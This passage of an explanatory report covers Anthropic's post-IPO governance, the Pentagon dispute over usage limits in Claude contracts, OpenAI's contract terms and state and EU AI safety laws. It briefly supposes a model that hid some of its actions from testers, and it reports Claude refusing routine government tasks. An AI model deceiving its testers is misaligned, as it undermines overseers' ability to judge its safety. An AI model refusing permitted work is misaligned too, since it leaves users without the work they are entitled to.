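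Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore direct the Class F share. (Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.) If no majority forms, the share generally follows the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to re-elect one of the three ordinary directors, three want to replace her and one abstains. If the Class A votes split 70 to 30 in her favour, the Class F votes split the same way, and she stays. The public can thus decide a question only when fewer than four founders agree on it.

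None of this was in the first confidential draft of the registration statement. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts, found that a later amendment added the founders' share. The founders had a legal reason to add it before the listing, because any step that strengthens founders' control of a public company tends to bring a lawsuit in Delaware, as happened to the internet company Cloudflare.

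The Class F share took votes from future investors and did not change the trust's four seats. But it weakened the trust indirectly, because anyone who wants to change the trust by a shareholder vote now has to deal mainly with seven people.

Class E exists for these special votes. An employee's weight in the class depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Employees who have given up much of their own gain might be more willing to accept a costly delay. But they might also want their chosen charities to receive as much as possible, which would make them less willing.

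### The founder sunset

Anthropic redeems the founders' Class F share without payment if too few founders remain in Founder LLC. For example, if their number drops from three to two on 1 January 2031 and stays below three through 31 March, 90 consecutive days have passed and a 450-day transition begins. When it ends in late June 2032, the employees' Class E shares disappear along with the Class F share. If a third founder returned in mid-March 2031, the count would presumably have to start again, because the 90 days must be consecutive.

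The main point open to dispute is which founders count, because the prospectus refers to "eligible" founders and sets conditions for eligibility.

However, the sunset's precise trigger has little to do with safety. It depends on how many founders are left, not on how they behave. The sunset also has no fixed date, so the Class F share could last for as long as three founders remain. With three members left, two would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

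Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the Class F share. The Class A shareholders would then elect the three ordinary directors, and the trust would keep its four. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Companies once widely used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the board. Anthropic's drafters also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's terms on the public benefit purpose.

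Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The drafters specified periods of 90 and 450 days elsewhere, but gave no measure for "responsible" or "long-term", and the purpose does not include the word "safety". If a new model could speed up cancer research by two years but also help criminals break into hospitals' computers, one director could cite the purpose as a reason to release it and another as a reason to hold it back.

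### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on 1 June. In April the trustees learn that the model hid some of its actions from testers, and they want to delay the release by three months. The founders think the problem is minor, and investors want the revenue.

The trustees would start by giving advice, one of the trust's functions, but Anthropic's managers can go ahead despite it. The trust has no vote on releases, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the registration statement.

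The trustees would next turn to the board, where their four directors could outvote the other three. But Class T directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement, so the trustees can ask for their votes but can't instruct them. If the two Amodeis and the investor's director oppose a delay, the trustees need all four votes. They may not fully control one of those seats, which thezvi calls "trickier" than the rest. If all four directors vote for the delay, the managers must obey, and the board can dismiss a chief executive who refuses.

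If one of the four directors sides with the founders, the trustees can replace that director, but they first have to find someone willing to join the board during a dispute. The new director then has to study the test results, since a vote for the delay within an hour of joining would be easy to attack in court as uninformed. The model will be released on 1 June unless somebody stops it, so those who want a delay have to complete every step before then.

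The founders have less formal power in this dispute than one might expect from the 50.1% figure. They cannot use the Class F share to remove a Class T director. They also cannot order the release by shareholder vote, because Delaware law leaves a company's management to its board. Their strongest formal move would be to change the trust with the employees' help. A change to the trust agreement alone might not need board approval. If the change required a charter amendment, Delaware law would normally require the board to approve it before the shareholders voted, and the trust's directors could refuse. In that case, the founders would do best to act early, while at least one of those directors still agreed with them.

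The founders also have leverage that doesn't come from the documents. They could threaten to leave and take the researchers with them, which is how Altman's supporters won at OpenAI. If leaving Anthropic also meant leaving Founder LLC, the departure of five or more founders would start the 90-day count, and the founders would lose their majority about a year and a half later. The trust would keep its board seats throughout, but the company might have lost most of its staff.

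Public investors can do very little except sell their shares. Amazon and Google have no votes, so they would exert any pressure mainly as suppliers.

### Who can sue over the public purpose

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit, the company's public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only shareholders can sue over that balance. The directors owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public purpose, so if criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital could not bring this kind of claim. State attorneys general do not supervise Anthropic as they do OpenAI's non-profit, because Anthropic is not a charity.

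As at OpenAI, shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have been about $22 billion. Since the listing, $2 million is enough, or about 24,000 shares at $83. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach that amount, so a group of employees could sue, as could a modest charitable foundation. Class N shareholders can sue too, because the threshold depends on shares, not votes.

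The trust, which Anthropic created to look after its mission, probably can't by itself ask a court to enforce that mission. It owns one share, which has no claim on profits and no market price, and the trustees own no shares. The trust would first need to find a friendly shareholder.

Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would face a test that is very lenient towards directors. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. In the dispute over the June release, a delay would easily pass this test, and so would a release if the directors had read the test results and had a reason for discounting them. The lower threshold after the listing also helps shareholders focused on profit as well as those focused on safety. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock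 can now sue on the ground that Anthropic gives too little weight to profit, and such plaintiffs are usually better funded.

### How much the trust protects

The case for the trust rests on its independence. Public investors, Amazon and Google can't vote the trustees out. The trust's majority on the board is already in place and can outlast the founders. Unlike most of OpenAI's non-profit directors, Anthropic's trustees do not also sit on the company's board, and they hold no shares in it. The Legal 500 describes the founders and the trust as two separate constraints, and a cautious founder majority would strengthen the trust, since investors could then hardly organise a vote against it. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's warnings to investors also mention delayed or abandoned opportunities, so a shareholder who objects to a delay can't easily claim surprise.

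Israel's answer about OpenAI is harder to count as a point in favour. Suddenly dismissing Anthropic's chief executive would require a vote of the directors, and the trustees can choose directors but can't tell them how to vote. That makes a rash dismissal less likely, but it slows a justified one just as much.

Critics complain that the founders can override the trust and, separately, that the trustees may never do anything the founders would want to override. The first complaint is correct, but an override would need the employees' support and would be very public in a listed company. It seems most likely to succeed when the founders and staff are united against the trustees, and then the threat of resignations might have forced the trustees to back down without an override.

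The second complaint seems more serious. Thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have, but none of the present five is known as a safety researcher. Cuéllar comes closest, having helped to lead California's working group on frontier models. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024. KSL names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at asking hard questions, but they would still depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them that a test result was alarming. No published term obliges the trust to act on such a result.

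Much therefore depends on what the founders want. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", take as long as it needed to be confident of their safety, and not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In thezvi's reading, the registration statement is more guarded, and Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant Anthropic's own releases and the filing refers to the general rate of progress. His promise is not in the charter, and he can withdraw it. A shareholder who relied on it when buying might claim that he had misled investors, but would have to prove that he did not mean it when he made it.

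## Limits on use in licences and government contracts

Customers who license a model decide how to use it from day to day, and the licence is the developer's main legal means of restricting that use. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned Anthropic's models from its systems because of a disagreement about two limits on use.

### From usage policy to contract term

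A usage policy binds only those who have agreed to it, and a model often reaches its user through other companies. Suppose Anthropic licenses Claude to a software company, which builds it into a product for an army supply office. Anthropic has no contract with the army, so to bind the office it has to require the software company to include the same limits in its contract with the office. If the office then breaks them, Anthropic can normally claim only against the software company, which may be reluctant to accuse an important customer.

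The Department of War began using Claude in March 2025 through partner platforms that had agreed to a usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer's limits do not always apply when another company supplies its technology. OpenAI had a blanket ban on military use until 2024, but TechRadar reports that the Pentagon could get OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where different policies applied.

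Breaches are easiest to detect when the developer hosts the model, so that customers send their requests to computers the developer controls or rents. Automated classifiers (smaller models that sort requests by risk) can flag a suspicious request at once, and staff can then review the account's history. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that it believed they were working for the Chinese state. It closed the hackers' accounts as it identified them, over roughly ten days.

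Licences for hosted models usually let the developer suspend an account on reasonable suspicion and terminate the contract for a serious breach, sometimes only after the customer has had a chance to fix it. Suing for damages is a much weaker remedy. Suppose a landlord uses Claude to reject tenants because of their race, which the usage policy forbids. If the landlord has paid every bill, the developer has almost no loss that a court could compensate. The tenants are seriously harmed, but they did not sign the licence and would have to rely on discrimination law.

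Anthropic gave up most of these tools when it supplied Claude Gov, its version for national security users. Once it hands over the model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst broke it, Anthropic would probably find out only from a whistleblower or the press.

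### Open-weight licences

Developers of open-weight models give up even more control, because anyone can download the weights and run them without telling the developer. Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates a use policy that includes a ban on military use, and a user whose licence Meta terminates must delete the model. Meta cannot check that the user has done so or take the model back. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said that they had no permission.

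The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, requires anyone who distributes the model to impose the same limits on the next user. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which is hard to enforce against a copy on a computer with no internet connection.

A developer might sue for copyright infringement instead of breach of contract, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces by adjusting billions of numbers. If it doesn't, the developer can rely only on its contract, and a person who got the weights from someone else may never have agreed to one. Some developers don't try to limit use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lists no forbidden uses.

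Claude Gov falls between a hosted model and an open-weight one. The department has a working copy that Anthropic cannot withdraw, but the copy doesn't improve, and the department depends on Anthropic for the next version. Anthropic could decline to supply that version or train it to refuse certain tasks.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which, roughly, the AI chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

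In the autumn of 2025, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, the department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency may be able to buy the location records of millions of phones legally, but until recently it could not have hired enough people to read them. On weapons, Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough. That objection could cease to apply as models improve, but the one about surveillance would hold until Congress changed the law.

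On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made a compromise harder by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government has normally kept for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California later pointed out that this second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

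Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, was still sending Anthropic draft contract language and wrote "we are very close here".

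### Two designations and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, one of the two, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the designation under this statute on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She held that Congress had meant covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government conceded that no statute had allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

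The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive made no difference. He also rejected the First Amendment claim, because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views.

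The two courts' accounts of the facts can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him. Lin was describing a model that the department already has, while training can affect the next one it receives.

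The risk to the department from the next model is less clear. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users. In California, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department and its contractors also test each new model before using it. Those tests would probably catch refusals of routine work but might miss refusals that occur only in rare circumstances.

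Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, objected that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not yet decided. For now, Anthropic has defeated the ban on all business with military contractors, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

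### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Because Hegseth had just refused Anthropic's two limits, observers speculated that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker (Astral Codex Ten, *All Lawful Use*). On 28 February OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), but not the full text, so any public interpretation relies on passages OpenAI selected. The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language and got no reply.

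The first clause allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", followed by the words "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to applicable law only repeats "lawful". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the rest also adds little. The department decides what its operations require, and since no established protocols for such systems exist yet, it could probably write them itself.

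The department agreed that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not prohibit this use. The term on "other high-stakes decisions" is conditional in the same way. OpenAI describes its red lines as "no use" for either purpose, without these conditions, so the published clauses prohibit less than the company's description suggests.

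The next sentence cites the department's Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, under which autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This requirement sets a condition for deploying autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Overall, the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always require a person to approve each attack.

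The department's intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches), the main surveillance statutes and the department's own directives. The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But nearly all monitoring is constrained in some way, and information that a data broker sells openly may not count as private. The department also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it.

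OpenAI and the department amended the surveillance terms on 2 March. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the department understands this to include tracking people through "commercially acquired" data. This looks like a gain for OpenAI, because the ban covers data that the department may be able to buy legally. But the new clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could use to narrow it, and it covers only intentional surveillance. If the department monitors a foreign suspect who telephones 300 Americans, it can say that it did not intend to monitor the Americans.

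OpenAI adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language that OpenAI quotes does not include this promise.

### "Lawful" at signing or at performance

A president or Congress may change the law after the parties sign, and the department can change its own policies at any time. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the current standards will still apply even if the government relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, confirmed on X that the company meant the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed".

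Howard and Versweyveld argue that a court would apply the law in force when the department uses the system. They start from the default rule that changes in the law affect existing contracts. In 1871 a railway settled an injury claim by giving a couple called Mottley free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railway could no longer honour the promise.

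Howard and Versweyveld's closest case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, which Congress later abolished. The contracts required the banks to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld stress that the Supreme Court took this to include future statutes. They also point out that parties who want to fix the law at the date of signing have a standard tool, the freezing clause, which is most common in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. The published extracts don't contain a freezing clause.

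The cases support Howard and Versweyveld's argument less than the wording does. In the Mottleys' case, a new law forbade what the contract had promised, while OpenAI is worried about a new law or policy that *permits* more. A government office that rents a building can promise not to hold public meetings there, even though such meetings are legal, without taking any power away from Congress. The department could likewise promise to keep to the 2026 rules after Congress has relaxed them. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable to the banks for breaking its promises, even though the new law remained in force. A company might therefore recover damages if the government broke a clear freezing clause, although Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the government.

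Suppose the department replaces Directive 3000.09 in June 2027 and drops the requirement to test autonomous systems in realistic environments. It then wants to use OpenAI's model in a targeting system that has passed only laboratory tests. Howard and Versweyveld's reading would allow this because the use complies with current policy, while OpenAI's reading would prohibit it because the 2023 version of the directive would still apply.

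OpenAI has an arguable case here. The contract cites the directive by date, and courts try to give every word some effect. The date would serve little purpose if any later version would satisfy the contract. Howard and Versweyveld answer that the sentence describes the directive without turning it into a promise, but "must undergo" is odd wording for a description.

If the new directive also says that drones may choose and attack targets without human control, Howard and Versweyveld are probably right on this point. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, and a court could easily conclude that the drafters dated the one document they wanted to keep fixed and left everything else free to change. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended wouldn't help OpenAI much unless the department shared that intention when it signed. Even if OpenAI won, it would preserve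 only the human control that the 2023 rules required, and those rules already leave room for autonomous weapons.

If a later directive is stricter, neither side would want the law in force at signing to govern, since the department would then claim a contractual right to do what its own rules forbid. OpenAI seems to want each use to comply with both the 2026 rules and the current ones, which the parties could have written in a sentence.

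### Prohibitions, references to law and technical safeguards

| Limit | What it covers | Who decides | If the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition, such as Anthropic's two exclusions | Named uses, even lawful ones | The customer first, and a court if the supplier learns of a breach and sues | Nothing changes |
| Reference to law, such as "all lawful purposes" | Only what law or policy already forbids | The department's lawyers first, then the courts | The limit changes too, unless the parties froze it |
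| Technical safeguard, such as OpenAI's classifiers | Whatever the safeguard can recognise | The supplier, before or during use | Nothing changes until the supplier updates it |

OpenAI relies mainly on technical safeguards. The department can access the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work. OpenAI argues that these safeguards protect its red lines better than a usage policy alone, which is surely true for breaches that a classifier can recognise. Anthropic could have complained about a breach only after it happened, and only if it had found out.

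Classifiers are worse at recognising the purpose of a request. If an analyst asks the model to match two million phone locations to names, the request is a breach if the phones belong to Americans but not if they belong to a foreign army, and the file may not show whose they are. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which its contract doesn't allow. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

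A safeguard can also conflict with the rest of the contract. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. The published extracts don't settle whether OpenAI would break the contract if a classifier blocked a lawful request during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds another risk, because a supplier that blocks requests with classifiers may be "manipulating" its product as much as one that trains the model to refuse them.

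OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. That threat is more useful for a hosted model than for Claude Gov, because OpenAI could cut off access. However, federal suppliers often have to keep working during a dispute, and OpenAI has not published its termination clause.

### The objection to private vetoes

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On this view, an unelected executive should not be able to forbid soldiers to do something that the elected president and Congress allow. The practical objection is stronger. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could plan around such a call during a missile attack. The department also says that an Anthropic executive questioned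 the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

Amodei replies that Anthropic accepts the military's right to make military decisions, and that its exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A supplier can set limits on how its product is used without directing military operations. The department can also buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

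This reply works well for limits agreed before signing, because the department then knows what it is buying, but not for exceptions that Anthropic would grant case by case. Anthropic presumably meant these exceptions as flexibility, but they gave the department its best example of a veto.

Both sides have also described the limits loosely in public. On 20 November 2026 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's petition for a rehearing as saying that the company had agreed to drop everything except the two prohibitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that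 OpenAI's principles of July 2026 repeat that its contracts allow "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause, however, has an exception.

OpenAI's answer to the objection is more deferential than Anthropic's. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. But if its description of the contract is accurate, OpenAI can block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with a model it had already handed over.

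## Safety duties set by law

Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate the limits in their government contracts, but some duties are imposed on developers directly by law. The law affects contracts in three ways.

The law can impose safety duties regardless of what a contract says. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars AI developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the most serious risks from reporting them to the state's attorney general. A safety tester who has promised never to discuss her work with outsiders can still tell the attorney general that a model threatens many lives, if she has reasonable cause to believe it does.

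A law can also make a company's own policy enforceable. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. Each company chooses what to promise in its framework, and the state can seek a fine if the company breaks those promises.

Finally, the parties can use the law as a trigger. In a *compliance clause*, a company promises its lender or customer to obey the law, so breaking a statute also breaches the contract. In a *change-of-law clause*, the parties agree on what happens if the law changes after they sign.

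### Frameworks as if-then promises

In a frontier safety framework, a developer mainly promises to apply stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. In OpenAI's, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, its capability is "Critical", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

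METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. In contract terms, the triggering event is a dangerous capability, measured by a set of tests, and the consequence is a safeguard or a pause. The developer itself makes the decision. Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" make most of the promises standards rather than rules, although xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty.

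### Anthropic's pause pledge and the conduct of rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher describes the reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

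Letting an outside party make the decision would relieve the pressure Karnofsky described, but it wouldn't address Kaplan's objection, because Anthropic would still be the only company that had to stop.

Other developers have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already creates may not count. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause,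 although Anthropic promised that if it used the clause it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Each of these reservations is reasonable for one company, but together they can lower standards. If several developers each allow themselves to release a model that is 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale, then after ten such releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was, without anyone having broken a policy. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) supports the form of Anthropic's clause, since it states openly how one company will respond to another, but objects that it only relaxes a commitment. A developer could as easily write a clause that strengthens one, by promising to pause if its two closest rivals do.

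### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

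Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal without devising new provisions. But every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. The lack of a verifiable definition is the biggest obstacle for an investor who wants to turn a framework into a covenant, because a court can't enforce a limit on "severe" risk without deciding what "severe" means.

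The percentages measure what companies have written rather than how safe they are. A developer can earn points for having a threshold even if it is far too high, and a careful developer that writes little down will score badly. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still included the pause pledge it later dropped.

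Two companies weakened parts of their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues criticize such changes mainly because the companies gave no clear reasons, whereas Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length.

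### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

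SB 53 covers "catastrophic" risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a clause like "all lawful purposes" could override state law.

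The 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as summarised by BillTrack50, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the text with one close to California's and removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. The legislature's stated intent, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is now "to create more transparency".

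New York's final RAISE Act also omits outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could therefore later define terms that the legislature left vague. Davis Polk, a law firm, expects the office and the state's attorney general to share enforcement. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and help pay for its work.

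Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main new requirement is a yearly audit, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for an American state AI law. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

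The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and following it. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a framework that includes risk tiers. According to the passage METR quotes, these tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The framework should therefore always contain a trigger that has yet to occur. The developer chooses the tiers, but the Commission can challenge them.

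| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Send to the AI Office and follow |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation of some models |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
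| Enforcer | Attorney general | Financial services office and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Most duties start on 1 January 2027, the framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

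The figures for New York's fines come from BillTrack50's summary of the amendment, and those for Illinois come from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. A developer therefore can't easily avoid all three.

The federal government could still displace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. The White House asked Congress to do so in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher.

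### A framework weakened before a release

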